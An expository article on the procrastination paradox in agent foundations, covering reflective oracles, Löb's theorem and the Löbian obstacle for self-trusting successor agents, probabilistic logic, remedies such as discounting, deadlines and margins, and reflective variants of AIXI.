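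The searches are different programs, so the oracle may assign each one its own q, and the forecasts no longer all have to be 1. But at most one agent can receive a forecast below 1. If agents 3 and 8 both did, agent 8 would be certain to press, so the search from agent 4 onwards would be certain to succeed and agent 3's forecast would have to be 1.

The early convention makes the agents press. If an oracle always answered 1, every agent would wait and no search would halt. Since not every possible oracle makes the searches halt, the actual oracle answers 0 ("false") about all of them. Each agent receives a 0 and presses, so S_0 in fact halts as soon as it has run agent 0.

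The agents have not foreseen anything, though, because the oracle would give the same answers about a search through a line of agents who could never press. This lack of foresight lowers agent 0's payoff if pressing yields 0.9 instead of 1 and the agents query at threshold 0.9. The oracle still answers 0, so every agent presses and receives 0.9. Agent 0 could have received 1 by waiting, because agent 1 was certain to press.

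No oracle can set q at the bottom of its range for every machine, although this would be desirable because the oracle would then answer 1 when a press was coming and 0 when none was. The machine W, which keeps calling the oracle about itself until it receives a 0, is a counterexample, since no answer matches its actual probability of returning 1. Fallenstein gives a similar argument against an oracle that reports outright whether a machine loops, because a program could consult such an oracle about itself and loop exactly when the oracle reported that it would not.

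### Waiting as a problem in dynamic programming

Mathematicians studied a similar failure in the 1960s, in problems with a single decision-maker. Dynamic programming is a method for making a sequence of decisions by comparing each immediate reward with the value of the situation it leads to. Suppose that at each step one person may press, which pays 1 and ends the problem, or wait, which pays nothing and leads to the same choice again. If V is the value of the best plan, it satisfies the optimality equation

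V = max(1, V).

Every V of at least 1 solves the equation. David Blackwell proved in 1967 that the best achievable return is the smallest nonnegative solution when rewards are never negative, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and there are countably many actions (reported in Peerzada, 2024, *Positive Dynamic Programming*). Here that solution is V = 1, which one can reach by starting from 0 and applying the equation repeatedly.

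With V = 1, pressing and waiting both satisfy the equation at every step, because pressing collects 1 now and waiting collects nothing but keeps an opportunity worth 1. Somebody who checks only this equation may therefore wait at every step and earn nothing. The value v of the plan "always wait" satisfies a different equation, v = 0 + v, which is true for every number. Blackwell's theorem applies here too, because a fixed plan is a problem with only one option at each step, so the plan's value is the smallest nonnegative solution, v = 0. For a plan that presses with probability a_i at step i, the equation is the forecast rule, and its smallest nonnegative solution is t_i.

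Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage identified the missing check. *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) explains their idea using the sum of the reward collected so far and the best value still available. A plan is thrifty if the expected sum never falls below the value available at the start, so no step loses any value. It is equalizing if the expected value still available shrinks to 0 over time, so none is left uncollected. A plan is optimal exactly when it is both. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, also credits Arie Hordijk with this result, and calls thrifty plans "conserving".

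Neither pressing nor waiting loses any value in the button problem, so every plan is thrifty and only the equalizing condition separates good plans from bad ones. The expected value still available after n steps is the probability that nobody has pressed yet, which tends to 1 − t_0. It stays at 1 for the plan that always waits, and tends to about 0.289 for press probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... In the line of agents, each agent counts only presses from its own position onwards, so the plan must be equalizing from every step, which requires the press probabilities to add up to infinity. The oracle's forecasts guarantee that each agent's choice is thrifty by the true standard, but the reflection conditions do not require the choices to be equalizing.

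Blackwell gave an example in which postponing is even more tempting. At stage n, a player can take 2^n − 1 dollars or toss a fair coin. Heads leads to stage n + 1, and tails ends the game with nothing. From stage 1, taking the money at once gives $1. Planning to toss once and then take the money is worth $1.50 on average, and planning to toss twice first is worth $1.75. Each additional planned toss raises the average toward $2, but a player who postpones forever receives nothing. Tossing is the only thrifty choice at every stage, but always tossing is not equalizing, so this game has no optimal plan. The button problem is easier because pressing at once is both thrifty and equalizing.

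This theory is also linked to countable additivity. Dubins and Savage worked with probabilities that were only finitely additive. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, restated their result for countably additive ones. In later lecture slides, *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming*, he points to a step in Blackwell's work that needs countable additivity. Suppose each reward is multiplied by a factor β below 1 for every step of delay. As β approaches 1, the discounted value of a plan approaches its undiscounted value if probabilities are countably additive, but may not if they are only finitely additive. The plan that always waits has a discounted value of 0 for every β, so the limit is also 0.

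For any fixed β below 1, the equation for a plan's value has only one bounded solution. Suppose two sets of forecasts between 0 and 1 both satisfied the discounted forecast rule, b_i = a_i + (1 − a_i)βb_(i+1). Their difference at agent i would be at most β times their difference at agent i+1, and so at most β² times the difference at agent i+2, and so on. Since no difference exceeds 1, the difference at agent i is at most β^n for every n, so it must be 0. Without discounting, β is 1, so the bound never falls below 1. If every agent waits, the gap between a forecast of 1 and the true value of 0 is the same for every agent.

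## The same failure in agents that reason by proof

The original version of the button problem predates reflective oracles, and its agents fail without using probabilities. Each agent reasons in a formal theory, which is a set of axioms with rules for deducing further statements. The agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press, and presses otherwise. The agents are idealised in that each can search through every possible proof. Their rule looks safe because an agent gives up its guaranteed payoff only when it can prove that it will get the same payoff anyway.

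Let D_i be the sentence "agent i or a later agent presses", and suppose that all the agents use the same theory T. Agent 0 may wait if it can prove D_1, and it argues as follows:

1. Agent 1 will either press or wait.
2. If agent 1 presses, D_1 is true.
3. If agent 1 waits, T proves D_2, since agents wait only when they have such a proof.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so D_2 is true, and therefore D_1 is too.
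5. D_1 is true in both cases.

So agent 0 waits. The same proof, with the numbers shifted, works for every other agent, so they all wait. D_1 is therefore false, even though agent 0 has proved it.

The error is in step 4, since the other steps only apply the agents' rule. Step 4 assumes that T is sound, meaning that every statement T proves is true. Most mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is sound. But agent 0's argument has to be a proof in T, so T must prove the statement "if T proves D_2, then D_2".

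### Why a theory cannot prove its own soundness

A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory T cannot prove its own consistency if it includes PA and a program can list its axioms. This already rules out a general proof in T of its own soundness, because soundness for the false statement 0 = 1 is the claim "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to T's consistency.

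Even if T can prove its soundness for a few harmless statements, such as D_2, this doesn't help. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, sets out the proof line by line. It uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". T can then prove each of the following:

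1. If T proves ψ, then T also proves "T proves ψ", because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
2. T can combine ψ with "T proves ψ" to get φ. So if T proves ψ, T proves φ.
3. By the assumption about φ, it follows that if T proves ψ, then φ.

The last line is ψ, so T has proved ψ. T therefore also proves "T proves ψ", and combining the two gives φ.

The argument works for any φ, true or false. Fallenstein and Soares describe how an agent whose theory proved its own soundness could prove that every available action was at least as good as its default action.

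Ahrenbach argues that the problem extends beyond formal proof. The derivation of Löb's theorem needs only a self-referential sentence and three general rules, which the usual logics of knowledge and belief satisfy. The most common logic of knowledge also has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If self-referential sentences are added to that logic, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. Ahrenbach objects to forbidding such sentences because people can reason about them and because game theory's definition of common knowledge is also self-referential. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics instead.

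### A consistent theory makes every agent press

If T does not assume its own soundness, the agents press. Agent j presses only if T fails to prove D_(j+1). An inconsistent theory proves everything, so if any agent presses, T must be consistent. A proof in T that some later agent presses would therefore yield a proof in T that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent T. So no agent finds a proof, and every agent presses.

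Fallenstein and Soares say that ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, "solves" the procrastination paradox through this inability to trust one's own theory. The agents get their payoff, but only because they can prove nothing useful about one another. For example, agent 0 cannot prove that agent 1 will press the button, even though agent 1 is certain to do so.

### The problem of trusting a successor

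This is a serious limitation for a machine that might rewrite its own program. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such machines in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which build successors of the same kind, which do the same in turn. They called this limitation the Löbian obstacle.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives a simple example, adapted from theirs. A machine is allowed to take an action once it has verified a statement A. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine then knows that A is provable, but it cannot conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. If the machine can show by a short argument that a proof of A exists but is astronomically long,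 it can never act on A.

Fallenstein and Soares give their agent a default action and a clever component that the agent does not fully trust. The component may suggest another action, with a proof that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid. An outsider can see that this design is safe, because the agent either takes the default or does something provably at least as good.

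The agent would need the same argument to justify building a successor with this design, but the argument assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving that assumption. Leaving its own program unchanged counts as building an identical successor, so the agent cannot justify doing that either.

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T_0 be ZFC, and let each T_(n+1) be T_n together with the assumption that T_n is sound. An agent that uses T_7 can then trust a successor that uses T_6, which can trust one that uses T_5. The agent can rewrite itself seven times before it reaches T_0 and has to stop, just as a hierarchy of halting oracles runs out of levels.

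### An endless series of theories

The limit would disappear if there were an endless series of theories T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, each proving the next one sound. No theory would have to prove its own soundness, and if all of them included PA, no successor would be weaker than PA. Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct such an infinite sequence of agents.

A theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong shows what is wrong with such a series. Yudkowsky reported it in the 2013 note on the paradox and named it the Procrastination Theorem. If each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The standard model of PA contains only the ordinary numbers, while a nonstandard model also contains numbers larger than all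 of them. So none of the theories in the series is true of the ordinary numbers.

The button argument gives a proof for any series of theories that a program can list. The program lets each theory refer to the later ones. Suppose agent i reasons in T_i and waits if T_i proves D_(i+1).

1. T_i proves that agent i+1 either presses, which makes D_(i+1) true, or waits because T_(i+1) proves D_(i+2).
2. T_i also proves that T_(i+1) is sound. In the second case D_(i+2) is therefore true, and so is D_(i+1).
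3. T_i has now proved D_(i+1), so agent i waits.
4. This holds for every i, so nobody presses and every D_(i+1) is false. Each theory has proved a statement that is false of the ordinary numbers.

The theories may still be consistent. T_0 proves that somebody after agent 0 presses. For each ordinary agent after agent 0, T_0 also proves that the agent waits, because the agent's proof is finite and T_0 can verify it. T_0 never proves a contradiction from these statements if it has a model in which the press happens at some step N beyond all the ordinary ones.

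Such a number N has predecessors N − 1, N − 2, and so on, but counting down from N never reaches an ordinary number, and counting up from 0 never reaches N. The waiting ends at step N in the model, but the actual line of agents has no step N, so the waiting never ends there.

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* said the distinction between consistency and soundness was what they had been missing. Each agent in the line can have a consistent theory and a valid proof and still be wrong about what its successors will do.

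An endless series of sound theories is possible if each one proves something weaker than soundness about the next. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists a note by Fallenstein on a series of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent. Consistency is enough to justify trusting a theory's proofs of statements of the form "for every n, such-and-such holds", if a program can check each case. If such a statement were false, PA could verify a counterexample, so any theory that extended PA and proved the statement would be inconsistent.

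Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time n, the AI does not destroy the world". With such a series, an agent can approve an unlimited number of rewrites that preserve this property. The statement "somebody presses at some step" has a different form because no single step can refute it. The agents therefore cannot use the series to justify leaving the button to their successors.

### Weaver's attempt with one theory

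Weaver, who attended MIRI's December 2013 workshop, tried to let all the agents use the same theory. His theory adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements with a perfect rational justification. If A holds, the theory allows the conclusion that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. It can then prove that all its theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem.

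Weaver also changes the agents' rule for acting so that whenever A would permit an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. This solves the problem of the assistant, since the machine can infer that A is assertible from the assistant's report and act on that. Weaver proves that if the original arithmetic theory is sound, the extended one never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible, assertibly assertible, or the same with more layers.

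Delegating the action to a successor is harder, because the first agent has to approve whatever the successor may later decide to do. Weaver considers two options. One forbids the successor to act, which turns it back into an assistant. The other lets agent i act if it can prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ_i times over, where κ_i = κ_(i+1) + 1. Each handover uses up one layer of assertibility, so agent i can approve a successor that needs one layer fewer.

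If κ_1 were an ordinary number such as 1,000, the layers would run out, so Weaver leaves the values unspecified. Only nonstandard numbers satisfy all the equations. The equations still never lead to a contradiction, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough ordinary κ_1 satisfies those.

Weaver concedes that the solution is nonstandard and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes fundamentally. His scheme doesn't seem to solve the button problem. If each agent only activates the next one, its action can still meet the rule, but no agent reaches the goal. The guarantee about false statements covers any ordinary number of layers, but κ_1 is not an ordinary number.

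A later post, *A simple model of the loebstacle*, also uses a single theory. Its agents search in a fixed order for proofs about their actions, and each can quit, continue or "explode". A sensible line of agents would continue forever. But if an agent has to consider exploding before it has a correct proof about continuing, it can no longer trust its successors. The post concludes that the strongest remedies for the obstacle make the theory inconsistent, while weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination.

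### Probabilities in place of proofs

Paul Christiano, working with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász in 2013, took a different approach. Their logic gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), including sentences about P. It satisfies a reflection principle for all rational numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The logic therefore assigns probability 1 to statements that give its own probabilities to any desired precision, though it may not assign probability 1 to statements of their exact values. For example, by the same reasoning as for the liar machine, the reflection principle forces the sentence "this sentence has probability below 0.3" to have probability exactly 0.3. The logic assigns probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only probability 0.3 to the claim that it is below 0.3. The proof that a suitable P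 exists uses the same kind of fixed-point theorem as the proof for reflective oracles.

This logic avoids Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein found that its agents can still put off pressing the button forever. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions the short technical report on this result, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic".

The reflection principle is enough to produce this kind of failure. Suppose agent i presses if P(D_(i+1)) is below 0.9, and waits otherwise.

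1. Suppose some D_i has probability below 0.9. D_(i+1) implies D_i, so D_(i+1) also has probability below 0.9.
2. By the reflection principle, the sentence "P(D_(i+1)) < 0.9" has probability 1.
3. If that sentence is true, agent i presses. The logic is therefore certain that agent i presses, so D_i has probability 1, which contradicts the assumption.

Every D_i therefore has probability at least 0.9, and every agent waits. Raising the cutoff to 1 does not help, since the same argument then shows that every D_i has probability 1.

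If the probabilities are strictly above 0.9, the reflection principle also makes the logic assign probability 1 to agent 0 waiting, to agent 1 waiting, and so on for each ordinary agent. But the logic still assigns a probability above 0.9 to some agent pressing. As in the endless series of theories, that press can only happen at a nonstandard step.

Researchers have continued to look for agents that can trust their successors without relying on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't block agents who reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents could preserve their properties from one version to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility and use updateless decision theory, which chooses a policy in advance instead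 of reconsidering after each observation. The failure of Christiano's logic is a reason for caution, because it shows that agents can escape Löb's theorem and still never press the button.

### How the three failures compare

In all three versions, an agent relies on a claim about its successors that rests on further claims about later successors. The versions differ in how they express the claim and in how much freedom they leave the agents:

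| | Series of theories | Probabilistic logic | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent i waits if | T_i proves D_(i+1) | P(D_(i+1)) is at least 0.9 | the oracle answers 1 about B_(i+1) at threshold 1 |
| What represents a later press | a sentence about all later agents | a sentence about all later agents | a machine defined through the next agent's machine |
| What connects one agent to the next | a proof that the next theory is sound | the reflection principle | the oracle's conditions |
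| What goes wrong | a false sentence has a proof | a false sentence has a high probability | a correct answer about a machine gives a false forecast of a press |
| Can anybody press? | no | no | yes, with any press probabilities |

Taylor called the proofs for the probabilistic logic and the oracle similar but not exactly analogous, because the logical proof doesn't define the future press by recursion. A logic can express "some later agent presses" in a single sentence, regardless of what the theory proves about it. Taylor's machine B_i doesn't express this directly. The machine S_i, which searches the line for a press, is closer to the logical sentence, but the oracle can still give the false forecast about it.

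A larger difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that the agents' rules force everyone to wait only in the two logical versions. With a reflective oracle, each agent's query is a tie, so waiting is only one possibility. If the oracle always answers 0, every agent presses, as do the agents who reason in a consistent theory that cannot prove its own soundness.

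## Which changes make the agents press

Taylor's agents fail because a forecast of 1 leaves each agent indifferent between pressing and waiting, and nothing makes that forecast true. One kind of remedy makes pressing strictly better than waiting, and another guarantees that somebody will press. All the remedies have drawbacks, and some stop working when the problem changes slightly.

### Discounting

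Suppose a press loses value with every step of delay. An agent receives 1 if it presses, g if the next agent is the first to press, g² if the one after that is, and so on, where g is below 1. Waiting is worth at most g, so the comparison machine E returns 1 with probability at least (1 − g + 1)/2 = 1 − g/2. This is above 1/2 for every g below 1 (for g = 0.99 it is 0.505), so under every reflective oracle every agent presses immediately.

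Taylor's machines can include the discount as a coin toss. If agent i waits, its forecasting machine flips a coin that lands heads with probability g, and returns the next machine's output only if it lands heads. This gives the discounted forecast rule from the comparison with dynamic programming, with g in place of β. A forecast from n agents ahead contributes at most g^n, so if every agent waited, every forecast would have to be 0, which rules out the false forecast of 1.

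The coin can also stand for a real danger. If there is a 1% chance at each step that the world ends before the next agent acts, agents who don't care when the button is pressed will behave as if g were 0.99.

With discounting, agents still rely on each other when they have a reason to. In the version where an agent that presses receives only 0.9, the undiscounted game has no equilibrium. With g = 0.99, a press ten steps away is worth 0.904 to an agent that waits, and a press eleven steps away is worth 0.895. One consistent pattern is therefore that every eleventh agent presses and the ten in between wait.

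The drawback of discounting is short-sightedness. With g = 0.99, an agent would wait 68 steps, but not 69, to double its payoff. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls this length the effective horizon, the number of steps after which half of the total weight is gone. For g = 0.95, it is about 14 steps. Hutter points out that every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

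An agent's horizon can also grow with its age. If step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), counting from 1, the effective horizon at step k is k steps. Hutter sees some appeal in such schemes, since people rarely plan further ahead than they have already lived. The button agents still press at once, because the next step always has less weight than the present one. The next step's weight is 1/3 of the present step's at step 1 and 0.98 of it at step 100.

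### A deadline

A deadline gives the recursion the base case it otherwise lacks, without making any agent prefer an early press to a late one. The last agent must press, as in the line of ten agents, and the earlier agents may wait because they correctly forecast that a later agent will press.

However, somebody has to know the deadline, and the agents' behavior can depend heavily on it. Hutter illustrates his claim that "immortal agents are lazy" with a single agent that gets no reward until it first switches from one action to another. Switching at step k gives a one-time reward of (k − 1)/k, so an agent that lives for m steps maximizes its reward by switching at step m. An agent with no deadline never switches and gets no reward, although it could have gotten a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

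*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes a similar case. An agent with a lifetime of T steps should output 0 for the first r steps and 1 for the remaining r², where r + r² = T. It switches after 10 steps if T is 110, and after 100 steps if T is 10,100. With an unlimited lifetime, it outputs 0 forever and earns nothing. This happens even to an agent that knows how its environment works, so better learning would not help.

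An agent can postpone its move forever if its deadline moves so that it always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. Designers may choose a moving deadline when they don't know the agent's lifetime. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) gives an environment where an agent that looks two steps ahead never makes its move and gets no reward. Hutter's example shows how this can happen. At step k, the agent sees that switching now gives a reward of (k − 1)/k and switching at the next step gives k/(k + 1), which is more. It plans to switch at the next step, then makes the same plan again when that step comes. A fixed lifetime avoids these changes of mind, but *Time Consistent Discounting* notes that the lifetime has to be known beforehand.

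If each agent values only a press at its own step or the next one, agents with a reflective oracle cannot all wait, because they don't assume that a successor will carry out their plan. If agent k + 1 were certain to wait, waiting would be worth nothing to agent k, so agent k would press.

### A minimum probability of pressing

A designer could leave the agents' goals unchanged and make each agent press with probability at least e, whatever the oracle answers. The press probabilities then add up to infinity, so some agent is certain to press and every forecast of 1 is true.

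The button may go unpressed for a long time. If each agent presses with probability exactly e, an average of (1 − e)/e agents wait before the first press. For e = 0.01, that average is 99, and the chance that nobody has pressed after 500 agents is 0.7%.

Random choices are more dangerous when some available actions are harmful. If a second button causes a disaster and the agents must also press it at least 1% of the time, the disaster is as certain as the press of the first button. The minimum probability would have to apply only to actions the designer knows are safe.

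Letting e shrink to 0 brings the failure back, because the limit can be the oracle under which nobody presses. So adding noise and then letting it vanish, which removes some bad equilibria in finite games, does not help here.

A minimum chance of pressing can also come from how the agents choose, without a separate coin toss. In some models of imperfect choice, agents take better actions more often than worse ones, and equally good actions equally often. In the button line, pressing is never worse than waiting, so such an agent presses at least half the time. On average, at most one agent waits before the first press.

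### A margin in favor of pressing

A designer can also break the tie directly by lowering the threshold at which the agent queries the oracle about E. Fallenstein and colleagues set it at 1/2. Suppose the designer lowers it to 1/2 − d/2. E returns 1 with probability (U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2, which is above the new threshold exactly when U₁ is greater than U₀ − d. The agent therefore presses unless waiting is better by at least d.

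In the button line, E is never below 1/2. With a margin of 0.02 the threshold is 0.49, so every agent presses immediately. An agent with this margin no longer waits just because another agent will certainly press, but it can still rely on a successor when it has something to gain. For example, it would turn down a sure 0.4 for a successor worth 0.5.

The agent can lose up to d on each choice, and these losses can add up. The designer also has to know which action to favor. A margin of 0.1 in favor of waiting has the same effect as a penalty of 0.1 for pressing, so at most one agent in the line would have any chance of pressing. If pressing already reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1, a margin in favor of pressing must be larger than 0.1 to make every agent press.

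When a margin d leads agents to accept slightly less than the best payoff, their choices can form an ε-equilibrium with ε = d. Some games with infinitely many players have no ε-equilibrium. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that one always exists if the game is repeated, each player has finitely many actions, and the payoffs depend only on the long run. The button payoff doesn't depend only on the long run, since a single press can change it from 0 to 1.

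### Continuous utility

Fallenstein suggested a more general remedy, which Taylor reported in the 2015 post. The agents' utility should be a continuous function of their actions. This means that for any tolerance, however small, there is a step after which nothing the agents do can change the utility by more than that tolerance. The button utility is not continuous, because a press by agent 1,000,000, or by any later agent, can change it from 0 to 1. With a discount, a press at step n changes agent 0's utility by at most g^n, so the utility is continuous.

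Fallenstein hoped that continuity would make it possible to prove that agents with a reflective oracle choose optimally. Taylor's post does not give a proof, but a short argument shows why one should exist. A program can turn the utility of an endless line into a single bit:

1. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while running the agents in order.
2. After each agent, calculate the range in which the utility must lie, whatever the later agents do.
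3. Return 1 once the whole range is above r, or 0 once the whole range is below r.

If utility is continuous, the range shrinks towards a single number, so the program halts with probability 1. It returns 1 with probability equal to the expected utility. The oracle's answers about such a program must be correct, so an agent that compares its actions in this way responds to what its successors will do. The agents therefore play a Nash equilibrium even though there are infinitely many of them. With the button utility, the range stays at 0 to 1 until an agent presses, so if none does, the program never halts, like the search machine S_i.

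Known results about infinite games are consistent with this. *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games* (2014) considers games in which players move in turn, with finitely many choices at each stage. If payoffs are continuous, an equilibrium always exists, even with countably many players. It may not exist if payoffs are only lower semicontinuous, which means that they can drop in the limit but cannot jump up. The button payoff is lower semicontinuous because pressing gives a payoff of 1 however late it happens, but never pressing gives 0.

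Equilibria always exist in these games if payoffs can jump up in the limit but cannot drop. An example is the goal that nobody ever presses a certain red button, where any failure happens at a definite step. But the oracle's forecasts can be wrong even when an equilibrium exists. A program that searches for a failure runs forever if there is none, so the oracle could forecast certain failure even though every agent leaves the red button alone. The agents would then be too pessimistic about their successors, whereas in the original problem they are too optimistic.

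For continuity, the losses from waiting must eventually leave almost no value, so a loss at every step is not enough by itself. Suppose the chance that the world ends is 2.5% at the first step and halves at each later step, so that the world lasts forever with probability above 0.95. If pressing has utility 0.9, the agents may all wait, each assigning a probability above 0.95 to a later press that never happens. A constant 1% chance at each step prevents this because the world is then certain to end eventually.

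Continuity also helps agents who reason by proof. Fallenstein and Soares replace the utility in their model with a discounted sum over time steps, whose weights have a finite total. An agent then has to prove that a new action's discounted sum is at least as large as the default's. This is equivalent to proving that, for every pair of numbers T and T′, the first T terms for the new action plus all the weight after T come to at least the first T′ terms for the default. If the quantities are computable fractions, a program can check each pair. An agent can therefore trust such proofs from a successor in the endless series of sound theories described earlier, and approve any number of rewrites. The claim that somebody eventually presses could not be put in this form.

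### A prize that grows

Discontinuous utility can cause a worse failure than indifference does. Suppose a press at step n has utility 1 − 2^−(n+1), which is 1/2 at step 0, 3/4 at step 1 and 7/8 at step 2. Each agent receives the utility of the first press at or after its own step. Delaying that press by one step always raises the agent's utility, but if the press never happens, the agent receives 0.

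With true forecasts, this game has no equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each agent would expect at least the prize for pressing now, and at least what its successor expects. Agent 0 would therefore expect at least as much as the prize for pressing at any later step. Those prizes get arbitrarily close to 1, so agent 0 would expect at least 1. But every outcome is worth less than 1, so this expectation cannot be true.

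Fallenstein and colleagues' existence theorem guarantees that these agents still have a reflective oracle. Let v_i be the forecast of the prize from step i on, produced by a recursive machine like Taylor's B_i. The same reasoning shows that v_i is at least 1, and a probability cannot exceed 1, so every forecast equals 1. Agent i then compares a prize below 1 for pressing with a forecast of 1 for waiting. Its machine E returns 1 with probability 1/2 − 2^−(i+2), which is below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0. No agent presses, so they all receive 0 despite their forecasts of 1.

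In the original problem this was one of many possibilities, because each agent's query was a tie. Here it is the only consistent answer, so choosing a better reflective oracle cannot help.

A margin of 0.01 can make the agents press, if each agent waits only when it expects to gain more than the margin by waiting. From agent 6 on, the prize for pressing is within 0.01 of 1, so those agents press whatever the forecast. Agent 5 would gain only about 0.008 by leaving the press to agent 6 (127/128 instead of 63/64), so it presses too. Agent 4 would gain about 0.016 by leaving it to agent 5, so it waits, as do agents 0 to 3. The first press comes at step 5, for a prize of about 0.984.

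The other remedies also work in this game:

| Change | First press | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 0 |
| Discounting with g = 0.99 | step 5 | 0.984 before the discount |
| A deadline after ten agents | step 9 | 0.999 |
| A minimum press probability of 0.01 | step 99 on average | 0.990 |
| A margin of 0.01 | step 5 | 0.984 |

None of these settings is the best possible. Reducing the margin to 0.001 moves the press to step 8 and raises the prize to 0.998, and a still smaller margin would raise it further. But a margin of exactly 0 reduces the prize to 0. The designer has to settle on some positive margin, and the problem gives no basis for choosing where to stop.

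Discounting works here because the discount soon outweighs the prize's growth. If the prize grew by 2% at each step, an agent with g = 0.99 would gain about 1% from every delay and would never want to press. But such a prize has no upper limit, so the theorems about reflective agents, which require utilities between 0 and 1, don't cover it.

Game theorists also deal with missing equilibria by enlarging the set of possible choices. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) does this for games where players choose from a continuum and payoffs drop suddenly at some point, by letting a player choose "just under" that point. The counterpart here would be a press that comes after every ordinary step but before "never". Adding it would give the game a solution in theory, but no agent in the line could make that press.

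### Whether endless lines matter

One objection to the problem is that endless lines of agents do not occur. A commenter on Taylor's post asked whether deferring to later agents in this way could lead to bad actions in any finite setting, and found the paradox hard to take seriously because so many ways of reasoning fail on infinite problems. The objection has some force, because in any finite line of agents who know where it ends, some agent presses under every reflective oracle.

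The same commenter suggested a reply. People see at once that the agents should press, even in the infinite case, so a theory that fails there has not captured how people reason, which is a reason to doubt its answers to other problems too. The commenter recalled this argument from *Vingean Reflection*, which MIRI announced in *New report* (2015) as part of its work on self-improving agents.

The reply is convincing for the original button, where pressing immediately guarantees the highest possible utility. It is weaker for the growing prize, because nobody can say which step is right. Even there, people can see that pressing at step 5 is better than never pressing, but the reflective agents do not.

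Taylor answered that the research was aimed at the infinite case. Its goal was an endless series of AI systems in which each could trust the next, and the paradox shows that a promising way of building that trust leads to false beliefs. The failure can also affect agents in a finite world. If a thousand agents model their future as endless because they know of no last step, they can all wait, and nobody presses the button.

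Taylor thought it was probably possible to prove optimality for continuous utility functions, but was less sure that people should want such functions. Taylor asked whether there is any time t such that a wonderful human civilization that lasted t steps and then died would be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. If the utility function is continuous, there must be. For example, if each good step counts and the discount is g = 0.99, the first 459 steps contain 99% of all possible value. Raising g to 0.999999 extends this to about 4.6 million steps, and the agents with the growing prize still press by step 18. However, any g below 1 still leaves such a limit.

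Someone who thinks that survival matters equally after any number of steps must therefore reject continuity. They could still use a margin or a minimum press probability, since both change how the agents choose without changing their goals.

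## Learning agents that predict their own policy

So far, every agent has known which programs the others run. Agent 0 in the button line can query the oracle about agent 1 because it has agent 1's program. An agent without that knowledge has to learn from what it observes, and researchers have been designing such agents with reflective oracles since 2015. Some of these agents also learn to predict their own future actions, which matters when an agent is considering whether to put off pressing the button.

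### Prediction by weighing every program

Solomonoff induction gives each program an initial weight that halves with every extra bit of length. After each observed bit, it multiplies a program's weight by the probability the program gave to that bit. Suppose there were only three hypotheses: "always 1" with weight 1/2, "1 and 0 alternate, starting with 1" with weight 1/4, and "fair coin tosses" with weight 1/4. Observing 1, 1 rules out the alternating sequence and leaves the other two with probabilities 8/9 and 1/9, so the next bit is 1 with probability 17/18. AIXI extends this method to actions. At each step it acts and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). Its hypotheses are programs that turn actions into percepts, and it follows the plan with the highest expected reward under their weighted average.

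Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit computable, but that a version that comes within a chosen ε of the best expected reward is limit computable. Because AIXI is uncomputable, it cannot model a world that contains another AIXI.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, removed this limitation by replacing ordinary programs with machines that consult a reflective oracle. Each hypothesis is a machine that reads the bits so far and returns the next one, with protected queries to ensure that it halts. The predictor works as follows:

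1. Draw a machine at random according to the initial weights.
2. Calculate the probability that this machine would have produced the bits observed so far. Keep the machine with that probability, and otherwise go back to step 1.
3. Output the machine's next bit.

In the example with three hypotheses, after seeing 1, 1, the predictor draws "always 1" half the time and always keeps it. It draws the fair coin a quarter of the time and keeps it in a quarter of those draws, so it keeps "always 1" eight times as often as the fair coin, the same ratio as before. The whole procedure is a machine with access to the oracle, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses.

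The predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any environment an oracle machine can generate. One such environment uses the oracle to find the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, then outputs that bit. As with the liar machine, the only consistent forecast is 1/2, the solution Fallenstein and colleagues give.
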